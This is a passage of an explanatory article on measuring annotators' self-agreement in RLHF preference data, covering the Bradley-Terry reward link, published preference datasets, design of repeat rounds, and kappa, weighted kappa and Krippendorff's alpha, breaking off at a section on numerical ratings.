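# Test-retest consistency as a measure of annotator reliability in alignment feedback

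## What annotator self-agreement means and where it enters alignment training

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgements of their responses. Annotators are often given a preference pair, two responses to the same prompt, and asked to pick the better one. They may also score a single response. Developers then adjust the model to produce more of what the annotators liked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also use this kind of judgement to test models after training.

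An annotator normally judges each item once. To measure test-retest consistency, researchers have the same annotator judge the same items again later, without seeing the earlier answers. The share of items that get the same answer both times is the annotator's self-agreement, also called intra-annotator agreement, and the remaining share is the flip rate. An annotator who repeats their answer on 80 of 100 items has a self-agreement of 80% and a flip rate of 20%.

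### From a click to a reward

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical way of turning human judgements into training data. An annotator working through the data firm Scale AI sees a prompt and two responses. She first rates each response on a five-point scale for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Then she marks one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and the dataset stores her choice as a number between −3 and 3. She cannot mark a tie, because the researchers wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. She can decline to choose only when both responses are too bad to compare.

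Three to five annotators judge each pair independently, and the researchers average the three closest answers. If those answers are −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to zero and the researchers drop the pair from training. Each remaining pair is stored as a short record with the prompt, the chosen response, the rejected response and the strength of the preference. Other projects don't use hired annotators. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, uses 6,858 website comparisons from users who wrote the prompt themselves and then voted for one of two results.

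Such records train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. The annotators never gave a reward, of course. They gave comparisons, and developers usually connect the two with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that a person picks A over B:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

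Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses, e is the constant 2.718…, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. The probability is about 0.73 if A's reward is higher by 1, about 0.88 if it is higher by 2, and about 0.27 if it is lower by 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to both leaves the probability unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute measure of quality.

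Training uses the formula to fit the reward model's scores to the annotator's choices. Suppose the model currently gives A a lead of 1, which the formula converts to a 0.73 probability that she chooses A. If she chose A, the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.73, or 0.31. If she chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and training narrows A's lead. Developers repeat this over thousands of pairs (6,766 in the training set of HelpSteer2-Preference) and then tune the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A single choice made on one afternoon therefore has a small effect on how the chatbot behaves.

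### What a single label leaves open

The record cannot show whether the annotator would have clicked the same way a day later. An annotator's choice probability is the chance that she picks A on a given pair if asked afresh. Suppose one annotator has a choice probability of 0.95 and another 0.55. Both will probably click A today, which would make their records identical. If asked again, the first would repeat her answer about nine times in ten and the second about half the time, assuming that neither remembers her first answer.

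The probability in the Bradley-Terry formula partly accounts for annotators' inconsistency, but it doesn't separate that inconsistency from disagreement between annotators. Suppose 100 annotators judge one pair and 73 of them pick A. A reward model can match that result by scoring A 1 point higher than B. The result could come from 73 people who would always pick A and 27 who would always pick B, or from 100 people who each pick A with probability 0.73. Both cases give the same labels and therefore the same reward model. Asking the annotators to judge the pair again would distinguish the two cases, because nobody in the first group would change their answer, while about 39 people in the second would.

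How much an annotator's inconsistency matters depends on its cause. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF captures genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) grant that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and that training on it is defensible. They worry about two other cases that the usual probability models do not distinguish from this one. The annotator may have no underlying preference, or her answers may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses on the screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point more mildly, describing preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, not as ground truth like the labels in a mathematical dataset.

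### Two annotators, five pairs

In an invented example that distinguishes the main terms, Ruth and Karim judge the same five pairs of responses on a Monday and again two weeks later. Their task is to choose the more accurate response in each pair, and an expert has separately determined which one that is.

| Pair | More accurate | Ruth, first round | Ruth, repeat round | Karim, first round | Karim, repeat round |
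|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | B | A | A |
| 3 | B | A | A | B | B |
| 4 | B | B | B | B | A |
| 5 | A | A | A | A | A |

Ruth gives the same answer in both rounds on all five pairs, so her self-agreement is 100%. Karim changes his answer on pair 4, so his is 80%. Between-annotator agreement, or inter-annotator agreement, is the share of items on which two different people give the same answer. Ruth and Karim match on pairs 1, 4 and 5 in the first round, so their agreement is 60%. In the repeat round they match on only two pairs, or 40%, although Ruth's answers have not changed.

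Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how far it captures what it is meant to capture. Ruth's judgments are more reliable than Karim's but less valid. She picks the more accurate response on three pairs out of five in both rounds, while Karim gets all five right the first time and four the second. Perhaps Ruth always picks the longer response, which would make her answers perfectly consistent but often wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, illustrates the distinction with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which makes it reliable but inaccurate. A thermometer whose readings vary at random is inaccurate too, so reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. Karim's single change of mind lowers his accuracy only a little, but if he changed his mind on half the pairs,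 he could not be right about most of them in both rounds.

Judgements can differ in annotator, item and occasion. Self-agreement varies only the occasion. Between-annotator agreement on the same item varies both the annotator and the occasion, because Karim and Ruth judge in different circumstances. Karim may be tired, for example, or may reach pair 4 just after reading something much worse. The 60% agreement in the first round therefore reflects both lasting differences between the two annotators and each one's own inconsistency. Both measures also average over items, so a single percentage does not show which pairs the flips or disagreements are on. The table shows that Karim's only flip is on pair 4, and that the lasting disagreement is on pairs 2 and 3.

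The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter treats raters, items and occasions as separate sources of variation in scores. Its main case is models answering test questions, where a model's particular strength on one question can't be distinguished from noise until the model answers it again. The same is true of people judging preference pairs. After only one round, Ruth's choice of B on pair 2 could be a slip or a settled opinion.

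### Borrowed from psychology and medicine

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures abilities and traits, has long relied on this kind of check. A person's score on a reading test or personality questionnaire depends partly on the day they take it. So psychologists give the same people the same test twice and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. A common rule of thumb counts 0.7 or more as good. The method has known weaknesses. A child who takes a reading test in September and again in June should score differently after a school year, and an adult who fills in the same questionnaire twice in quick succession may answer from memory the second time.

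In medicine, when a patient's blood value changes between two visits, the question is whether the patient has changed or the measurement has varied. Clinicians therefore often set a "critical difference" in advance and treat any smaller change as possibly just measurement variation. The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman published methods for studying repeatability in 1986.

Survey research is the field closest to preference labelling, because it also asks people for opinions they may not have. Ghafouri and colleagues cite 1964 work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that on several issues the earlier answer barely predicted the later one. Many respondents apparently had no settled view and answered because someone had asked. Choosing between two concrete responses is often easier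 than taking a position on a policy, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable answers where one response is clearly better. They expect less stable answers where the choice depends on values, for example when annotators judge political neutrality or emotional support. Detecting this instability requires a dataset with items that the same annotator judged in more than one session.

### What current preference datasets report

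NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference is one of the larger open datasets of 2025, with 40,476 preference pairs and more than 6,400 annotators. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair and reported a weighted kappa of 0.890 between them. (Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.) This very high figure describes the data after the researchers kept only the three judgments per pair that agreed best and discarded pairs on which even those three were more than two steps apart.

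The earlier HelpSteer2-Preference shows roughly how much such cleaning can raise agreement, because Wang and colleagues published the figure at each stage. Agreement on the raw answers was 0.489. Keeping the three closest answers and dropping the widely spread pairs raised it to 0.843, and removing the pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. This filtering raised agreement without making any annotator's judgement steadier. It removes outlying answers whether they are slips or considered views that the annotator would repeat a month later. For HelpSteer3-Preference, neither the dataset description nor the annotation guidelines mention one person judging the same pair twice.

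Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger still, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries, who choose among four responses at a time. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built it to study how preferences differ between people, and they describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts, while two well-known earlier datasets, HH and PRISM, have one annotator per prompt by their count. Their account of the collection and quality checks includes no agreement coefficient and no repeated judgements by the same person. The schedule would have allowed a repeat round, since Meta collected the data in two waves, in April and May and then in September and October 2025. Meta used the second wave to recruit people from groups that were underrepresented in the first.

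*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a smaller dataset about how AI assistants handle personal information, rules out a repeat round by limiting each of its 599 annotators to one submission of six items. This limit spreads the judgements over many people. After committing to an answer, annotators see an AI-generated comparison of the two responses and may revise what they wrote. But they can still see their earlier answer and they have new information, so a revision is weak evidence of whether they would have changed their answer unprompted.

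Projects of this size check their annotators in other ways. During training for Community Alignment, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, in which only one of the four responses was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other three responses might be a recipe, a joke and text about a Mediterranean cruise. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 people who failed several quality or performance checks. For the 64,390 video pairs of *Reward Lightning* (2026), annotators first rated a pilot batch of 200 pairs and discussed their disagreements, repeating this until their agreement with one another stabilized. The researchers later included 5% trick pairs to test attention. These checks catch people who are not reading, but they do not test whether a careful reader would make the same choice again on a close pair.

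Some smaller studies do collect repeated judgements. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated a subset of images again after six months, and the two sets of ratings agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.54. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about them, rests on 821 judgements from 87 people. Ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same response on 51 of 75, or 68%, though the small sample makes this a rough estimate. Where they had first called one response "much better", they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% where they had called it only "slightly better". The researchers therefore left out the weaker preferences when they tested models.

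## Setting up the repeat round

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% self-agreement on an unusual set of pairs. For each participant, the researchers generated 100 pairs of responses, had a language model rank them mainly by how much the use of memory had changed the response, and kept the top 15. Participants therefore saw few close pairs, which are probably the ones people change their minds about most. The figure also depends on the three-day wait, how the pairs were displayed, and which ten people came back. Anyone planning a repeat round has to make these choices before it starts, because later analysis can't fully correct for their effects.

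### Which items to repeat

To estimate self-agreement for a whole dataset, researchers should use a computer to draw a random sample from the items each annotator has already judged. Easy and hard items, and those from the start and end of a shift, then all have the same chance of being chosen.

Self-agreement on disputed items can differ from self-agreement across the whole dataset. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) took 50 items from each of four language datasets, all of which the original annotators had disagreed on. This suited their aim of learning why annotators disagree, but their results don't describe the four datasets as a whole. Suppose 20% of a dataset's pairs are disputed, and annotators repeat their answer on 60% of those and 85% of the rest. Self-agreement across the dataset is then 80%, but a repeat round limited to disputed pairs would put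 it at 60%.

A team that cares about both can repeat 150 disputed pairs and 150 others, and weight the two results by each group's share of the dataset. In the example, this gives the correct 80%, while a plain average would give 72.5%.

Choosing items based on the annotator's first answers is riskier, for instance if the team sends back only the labels that look wrong. An annotator who picks A with probability 0.9 on every pair in a batch will give the same answer twice on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But if the team repeats only the pairs on which she picked B, she will pick B again just 10% of the time, and a fairly consistent annotator will look very unreliable. It is safest to draw the sample before anyone looks at the answers.

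Existing datasets sometimes contain repeats by accident. Pizzorno (2026), in *Correction as Annotation*, analysed the grammar of inventories from medieval Marseille, which are so formulaic that 64 sequences of words recurred in annotation rounds weeks or months apart. Pizzorno's decisions on them matched more than 99% of the time. The paper treats this as an upper bound, since a stock phrase is easier to analyse the same way twice than an unusual sentence. Each round also started from a model's draft analysis, so some of the consistency may come from the model.

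*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies a looser version of this idea to preference data. It looks for very similar items that the same annotator judged, and counts them as inconsistent if their scores differ by at least 15 points. This requires no new labels, but two similar responses may deserve different scores. The result also depends heavily on what counts as similar. When Pizzorno required word sequences to be at least 70% alike, the annotator's choice of which word governs which matched 99.7% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 50% reduced this to 87.8% for the same annotator and annotations.

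### How long to wait

If the wait is too short, annotators may remember what they answered. Suppose an annotator's true self-agreement is 75%, but she remembers her answer on a fifth of the repeated pairs and gives it again. Her measured self-agreement will be 80% (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 75). If the wait is too long, annotators' views may have changed, or the team may have revised its guidelines, and the flip rate will include those changes too.

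Few researchers have studied how the interval between annotation rounds affects consistency. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported self-agreement. Fifteen of those give too little detail to work out the interval. Most of the others repeated items within the same session, and the rest waited from a few minutes to a year. Only two of the 56 investigated the interval's effect, and neither used preference pairs.

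In *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2010), annotators linked each character of a Chinese sentence to the English words that translate it. The researchers compared an annotator's earlier and later links using an F-score, which combines the share of later links found in the earlier set with the share of earlier links found in the later set, and is 100% if the two sets are identical. The score was 98.15% after one week, 97.07% after two weeks and 94.51% after a month.

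These scores are high, as expected for a task with detailed rules, but the mismatch roughly tripled, from 1.85% to 5.49%. The decline is fairly even, at about one percentage point a week. If fading memory were the only cause, the scores should level off once annotators had forgotten their answers. They don't level off within the month, which suggests that annotators were also slowly changing how they applied the rules. Three scores are weak evidence for this, though, and the paper does not state how many annotators or sentences the scores are based on.

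In the other study, *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) asked crowdworkers to rate how positive or negative English words and short phrases are, on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. They presented 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. Workers gave a different rating on 37% of these repeats, and those pairs of ratings differed by 1.27 points on average. Kiritchenko and Mohammad grouped the repeats into 12-hour periods and found that inconsistency rose as the gap grew longer.

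Memory is a more likely explanation here because some of the gaps were only minutes long. The comparison may also confuse the effect of the gap's length with differences between workers. If the gap depended on when a worker returned, the long gaps came from workers who spread the job over several days, and they may differ from those who finished in one sitting.

Abercrombie and colleagues drew on both studies in choosing a two-week interval for their own experiment. Two weeks is a reasonable default for preference pairs as well, though the evidence for it comes from word links and sentiment ratings rather than chatbot responses. A longer wait makes sense if annotators judge only a few dozen memorable pairs, and a shorter one if the guidelines are about to change. A team that wants to know how much the interval matters can randomly assign half the repeats to three days and half to four weeks,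 which requires no more annotations than using the same interval for all of them.

### Hiding the repeats and reversing the order

Annotators should not see their earlier answers, and ideally should not know which items are repeats. This means clearing pre-filled answers, blocking access to past work and mixing the repeats in with new items. A team can do this without deceiving annotators by telling them at the start that some items will repeat, but not which or when.

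*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) hid repeats within a single session. Eight annotators rated how similar two responses were, and each saw three of their pairs a second time with the responses swapped. At least 12 other items came in between, and the first and last items were never repeats. Rearranging what is on the screen makes repeats harder to recognise. Two studies of which patient should get a donor kidney also shuffled the patients' listed features (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*; Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025, *Moral Change or Noise?*).

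Swapping the left-right order of the responses disguises a repeated pair and also helps show whether position affects the annotator's choices. An annotator who always clicks on the left will have 100% self-agreement if the order stays the same and 0% if it is reversed, and neither figure reflects her opinion of the responses. To find out how much of an annotator's consistency comes from position, a team should keep the order on a random half of the repeats, reverse it on the other half, and record both the response she chose and the side she clicked.

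Most position bias is milder than this. Suppose another annotator picks response A 90% of the time when it is on the left and 70% of the time when it is on the right. She gives the same answer on 82% of repeats if A is on the left both times (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and on 58% if it is on the right both times. Her consistency therefore averages 70% when the order is kept, and it is 66% when the order is reversed (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

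The gap of 4 points is the square of her position effect, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This holds in general. If $p_L$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that she picks A when it is on the left and on the right, then

$$\text{self-agreement}_{\text{same order}} - \text{self-agreement}_{\text{reversed}} = (p_L - p_R)^2$$

with the same-order figure averaged over the two possible orders. Squaring makes small numbers much smaller, so a mild bias leaves hardly any trace in the gap. A team that finds no difference between the two halves has ruled out the annotator who always clicks left, but not the one whose choices shift by 20 points.

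A mild bias is easier to detect by counting left clicks in the first round. If the order there was random, an annotator without position bias should click left about half the time. The annotator in the example clicks left 60% of the time, which would usually stand out after 200 pairs. But an annotator who leans left on some kinds of pair and right on others can still end up at 50%. These opposite shifts still add to the gap, because they are squared and so can't cancel out. Part of the gap may come from memory, though, because a pair is easier to recognise in its old layout.

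The average of the two halves is the best single figure to report, because it is what a team would get by randomizing the order each time an annotator sees a pair.

### How many repeats

With few repeats, luck has a large effect on the result. An annotator who repeats her answer 75% of the time in the long run may easily do so on 12 of 20 pairs, or on 18. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 out of 100 studies. Its approximate half-width, or margin, is

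$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

where $s$ is self-agreement written as a fraction and $n$ is the number of repeats.

| Number of repeats | Margin if true self-agreement is 75% |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±19 points |
| 50 | ±12 points |
| 100 | ±8.5 points |
| 290 | ±5 points |
| 1,150 | ±2.5 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many repeats. Narrowing it from ±19 to ±5 points is usually worth the money, because consistency rates of 56% and 94% would call for very different decisions about a dataset, but narrowing it further to ±2.5 points usually isn't.

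Published repeat rounds are often at the small end of this table. The eight annotators in Qiu and colleagues' study produced 24 repeats for each type of rating. For overall similarity, 16 of the 24 repeats (67%) matched the first rating exactly. No rating moved by more than one point on the five-point scale, and the researchers describe the annotators as highly stable. That may be right, but with a margin of 19 percentage points, the true rate of exact repetition could be anywhere from about 48% to 86%.

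Comparisons between groups need even more data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports self-agreement about 15 points higher for strong preferences than for slight ones, based on only 46 and 29 repeats respectively. The margin of error on that difference is about 22 points, so the difference could be due to chance. People are plausibly more consistent when they feel strongly, but this experiment is too small to establish that.

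The formula is also unreliable near 100%. If an annotator repeats all 20 answers, it gives a margin of zero, even though 20 pairs are too few to prove that she never changes her mind. The Wilson interval, which most statistics packages include, avoids this problem and puts her true self-agreement at 84% or higher.

A more common mistake is to treat all repeats as independent when many come from the same person. Suppose ten annotators each repeat 29 pairs. The 290 repeats would give a margin of ±5 points if they were independent. But if some annotators are very steady and others mostly guess, the result depends on which ten the team happened to hire, and collecting more repeats from the same ten would not change that.

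Resampling annotators, a form of the bootstrap, gives a confidence interval for self-agreement. For a study with 50 annotators, a computer draws 50 names at random, putting each name back after drawing it, so the same name can come up more than once. It then calculates self-agreement from all the repeats of each person drawn, counting them once for each time the name came up. It does this 2,000 times and sorts the results. The range from the 50th to the 1,950th result is the 95% interval. Resampling individual items instead would break up each person's answers and usually make the interval too narrow. With only ten annotators, the interval is unreliable even when annotators are resampled.

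A rough adjustment is enough for planning. If annotators' true rates typically lie about 10 points above or below an average of 75%, and each person repeats ten pairs, then 500 repeats give about as much precision as 345 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3.8 to 4.6 points. More precision is lost if fewer people do more repeats each, so it is better to ask many annotators for ten repeats than a few for a hundred. Giving annotators different pairs also helps, because otherwise the result depends too much on a few items.

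If an annotator judges the same pair five times, her answers yield ten comparisons, but she has still made only five judgements. Pizzorno warns that treating each comparison as separate evidence makes the sample look larger than it is. Collecting only two judgements per pair avoids this problem.

### Annotators who do not return

In most studies, many people never finish the repeat round. Abercrombie and colleagues began their experiment with 30 annotators, 16 of whom completed both rounds of all four tasks. Keswani and colleagues planned five sessions and had 1,410 participants, of whom 1,227 passed every attention check. Only 404 of those completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five.

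Losing annotators before the repeat round widens the confidence interval, but the greater danger is that those who return differ from those who don't. They may be more conscientious or have found the work easier. Suppose half of 100 annotators have a self-agreement of 85% and the other half 65%, for a true average of 75%. If 40 of the more consistent group return and only 20 of the others, the average in the repeat round will be about 78%. A larger study with the same pattern of dropout would also get about 78%, but its narrower confidence interval would be more misleading.

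Exclusion rules can have the same effect. Boerstler and colleagues excluded anyone who gave fewer than 300 of the 600 requested responses, and dropped every session in which a participant failed an attention check. This is reasonable for a study of considered moral judgement. But if a company wants to know how noisy its training labels are, and inattentive annotators' labels are still in the training data, the estimate should include their repeats. The simplest solution is to report the figure with and without the exclusions.

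Everyone who drops out has already done the first round, so a team can check whether they differed from those who returned by comparing how long the two groups spent on each pair, how often they failed attention checks and how often they agreed with other annotators. The team can also calculate how much dropout could change the overall average. In the example, the 60 annotators who returned averaged 78% self-agreement. If the missing 40 all answered at random, their self-agreement would be about 50% and the overall figure 67%. If they were perfectly consistent, the overall figure would be 87%. Because this range is so wide, preventing dropout is better than correcting for it. Paying a bonus for completing both rounds helps, and so does placing repeats in annotators' normal work, where there is no separate round to skip.

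### A protocol for 50 annotators

Suppose 50 annotators each judge 200 preference pairs, for 10,000 labels in all, and the project will collect more later. The aim is to estimate overall self-agreement to within about 5 points.

1. Before looking at any answers, draw ten of each annotator's 200 pairs at random. Write down the exclusion rules and the planned analysis at the same time.
2. Show each repeat about two weeks after that annotator first judged the pair. Keep the instructions, the interface and the pay the same, and give no feedback on individual answers in between.
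3. Mix the ten repeats with 40 new pairs. Leave at least a dozen items between a repeat and any other pair with the same prompt, and don't put a repeat first or last.
4. For each annotator, keep the response order on five randomly chosen repeats and reverse it on the other five.
5. For every judgement, store the annotator, the pair, the time, which response was on the left, which one the annotator chose and how long the choice took.
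6. Report self-agreement overall and for each order, with intervals from resampling annotators. State how many annotators started, how many returned and how the two groups compared in the first round.

If 40 of the 50 annotators return, the team will have 400 repeats. Repeats from the same person are not independent, so these give about as much precision as 275 independent ones, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The margin for comparing the two orders is wider, at roughly 8 or 9 points, so the team should also count left clicks across the first 10,000 labels. Ten repeats per person are too few to rank individual annotators, because the margin for one person is about 27 points.

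The repeat round requires up to 500 extra labels, or 5% of the original collection. At three minutes per judgement, that is up to 25 hours of paid work. The 2,000 new pairs that hide the repeats add no cost if the project needed them anyway. If collection has already ended, the team can either pay for new pairs just to hide the repeats or show the ten repeats on their own and accept that annotators are more likely to recognise them.

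## Calculating self-agreement

How to score a repeat round depends on the kind of answer annotators give. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) matches measures to data types for agreement between different annotators. The same formulas work for self-agreement, with one annotator's two sets of answers in place of two annotators' answers.

| The annotator gives | Calculate |
|---|---|
| A choice between two responses | Share of repeats with the same choice |
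| A category, such as safe or harmful | The same share, overall and per category, plus Cohen's kappa |
| A graded preference, such as "slightly better" | Share with the same preferred response, plus weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| A numerical rating | Intraclass correlation and standard error of measurement |

### Choices and categories

Suppose an annotator judges 100 preference pairs twice, with these results:

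| | A in repeat round | B in repeat round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in first round** | 40 | 16 | 56 |
| **B in first round** | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| **Total** | 56 | 44 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of repeats on the diagonal, (40 + 28) / 100 = 68%. That is also the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where a move from a preference to "about the same" counts as a flip. Researchers who allow ties should decide how to count such moves before looking at the data.

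Some of these matches would happen by luck. The annotator chose A on 56% of the pairs in each round. If her two rounds had nothing to do with each other, she would still choose A twice on 31% of pairs (0.56 × 0.56) and B twice on 19% (0.44 × 0.44), which makes 51% after rounding. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement above this chance level and divides it by the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.68 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} = 0.35$$

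Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is negative if the two rounds match less often than expected by chance.

For preference pairs, kappa adds little to the percentage of self-agreement. The labels A and B are usually assigned arbitrarily, so each gets about half the choices and chance agreement is about 50%. Kappa is then roughly twice the self-agreement minus one, so self-agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5, and 90% gives 0.8. It is simpler to report the percentage and remind readers that guessing gives 50%.

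Kappa can also be badly misleading on preference data. Many datasets store each pair as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. If a team keeps those labels, every first-round answer is "chosen" by definition. With 68% self-agreement, the repeat answer is "chosen" on 68% of pairs, so chance agreement is also 68% and kappa is zero. The labels should come from something fixed before the first judgement, such as the order in which the responses were generated.

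Kappa is more useful when one category is much more common than the other. Suppose another annotator labels 100 responses as safe or harmful:

| | Safe in repeat round | Harmful in repeat round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe in first round** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Harmful in first round** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If an annotator labels 90% of the responses safe in each round and repeats her answer on 90% of them, her raw agreement is 0.90. Labeling 90% safe at random in each round would give an expected agreement of 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so her kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

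The table also shows that she repeated "safe" on 85 of 90 responses (94%) but "harmful" on only 5 of 10 (50%). If the project aims to find harmful responses, the 50% matters more than the overall 90%, and a report should give both.

With so few harmful labels, kappa is very sensitive to individual answers. If one of the five items labeled harmful both times had been labeled harmful only the first time, and another only the second, raw agreement would drop from 90% to 88%, but kappa would drop from 0.44 to 0.27.

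*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when a chatbot should apply what it knows about a user's preferences, contains an extreme case of high agreement with a low kappa. Two people checked whether the user's request was answerable in 400 situations and agreed on 97.75% of them. One judged the request unanswerable in three situations, and the other did so in six different ones. Chance agreement was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. On another question, both people gave all 400 situations the same label, which left kappa undefined because its formula became zero divided by zero. One person's two rounds would produce the same results if the labels were the same.

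One alternative to kappa is Gwet's AC1. *ragR* (2026), a software package for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, reports both. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, the estimate is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of answers in one of them. For the safe-harmful table, the estimate is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

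AC1 avoids the collapse in *PairPref*, but its value of 0.88 suggests excellent reliability for an annotator who repeats only half of her "harmful" labels. Neither coefficient is a good substitute for reporting the four counts, which takes one sentence.

Researchers often describe kappa values with a 1977 scale on which 0.35 is "fair" and 0.44 is "moderate". James notes that these thresholds are not universally accepted, and applying them here would rank the safety annotator above the preference annotator even though the two did quite different tasks. A confidence interval is more useful than a verbal label, and it can be calculated for every coefficient in this section by resampling annotators, as described above for raw agreement.

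### Graded preferences

Many projects also ask how much better the preferred response is. The next table splits the 100 preference pairs by strength. The annotator still prefers the same response on 68 of them.

| First round ↓ / Repeat round → | A much better | A slightly better | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A much better** | 14 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| **A slightly better** | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
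| **B slightly better** | 3 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| **B much better** | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

She gives exactly the same answer on only 42 pairs, and ordinary kappa is 0.22. This seems harsh, because it treats a move from "much better" to "slightly better" as no different from a complete reversal. Weighted kappa counts larger moves as larger disagreements:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the average disagreement expected by chance. With linear weights, disagreement is the number of steps between the two answers. In the table, 46 repeats differ by one step, 10 by two and 2 by three, so $D_o$ is (46 + 20 + 6) / 100 = 0.72. Pairing first and second answers at random, while keeping the overall frequency of each answer, gives a $D_e$ of 1.17. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.72/1.17, or about 0.39.

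Quadratic weights square the number of steps, so a three-step move counts nine times as much as a one-step move. With these weights, $D_o$ is 1.04, $D_e$ is 2.22, and weighted kappa is 0.53. The same 100 repeats give kappas of 0.22, 0.39 or 0.53 depending on the weights, so a kappa for graded preferences is hard to interpret unless the report states which weights were used.

Both sets of weights treat a change from "A slightly better" to "B slightly better" as equal to a change from "A much better" to "A slightly better". These changes affect reward model training very differently, because only the first reverses which response the model should score higher. The main figure should therefore be the share of repeats in which the annotator prefers the same response, with weighted kappa as a supplement.

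Krippendorff's alpha uses the same formula, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and the analyst again chooses how to measure the distance between answers. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends it for messy data because it allows any number of judgements per item and can handle missing ones. It therefore suits a repeat round in which some items are repeated once, some twice and some not at all.

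For two complete sets of category labels, alpha is close but not identical to Cohen's kappa, though James describes them as equivalent. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each round's own label frequencies, while alpha pools the rounds and makes a small correction for sample size. Both round to 0.35 in the first table of this section.

Kappa and alpha differ more if the annotator's standard shifts between rounds. Suppose she calls 90 of 100 responses safe in the first round and only 70 in the repeat round, with all 20 flips going from safe to harmful. Kappa is 0.41 and alpha is 0.38. Neither coefficient measures the direction of the flips, which is the most important fact about this annotator and is obvious from the counts.

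*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) reports weighted kappa on repeats. Five experts graded answers from a chemistry assistant on qualities such as completeness and relevance. Most grades had three levels, scored 0, 0.5 and 1. Five of the 35 questions were duplicates. The experts repeated their exact grade 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69, although 25 repeated answers is a small sample for either figure.

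Granqvist and colleagues point out that weighted kappa is not strictly appropriate for their "scope adherence" scale, because doing too little and doing too much are opposite failures rather than the two ends of a quality scale. The labels on that scale were below target, on target and above target.

Pooling scales can also raise a coefficient. In the same study, agreement between the experts, measured with a version of kappa for several annotators, was 0.63 on completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 on the other three scales, but 0.54 when all four were pooled. Part of the pooled figure comes from differences between the scales.

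The effect can be much larger. Suppose an annotator labels two kinds of content without reading any of it, calling 90% of the first kind safe and 10% of the second. Within each kind, her kappa is zero. When the two kinds are pooled, half her answers are safe and half are harmful, so chance agreement drops to 50%, while her raw agreement is still 82%. Her kappa is then 0.64, which counts as "substantial" on the 1977 scale. Pooling a lenient and a strict annotator has the same effect. It is safer to calculate kappa separately for each task and annotator and then average, or to report raw agreement if the groups are too small for that.

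### Numerical ratings

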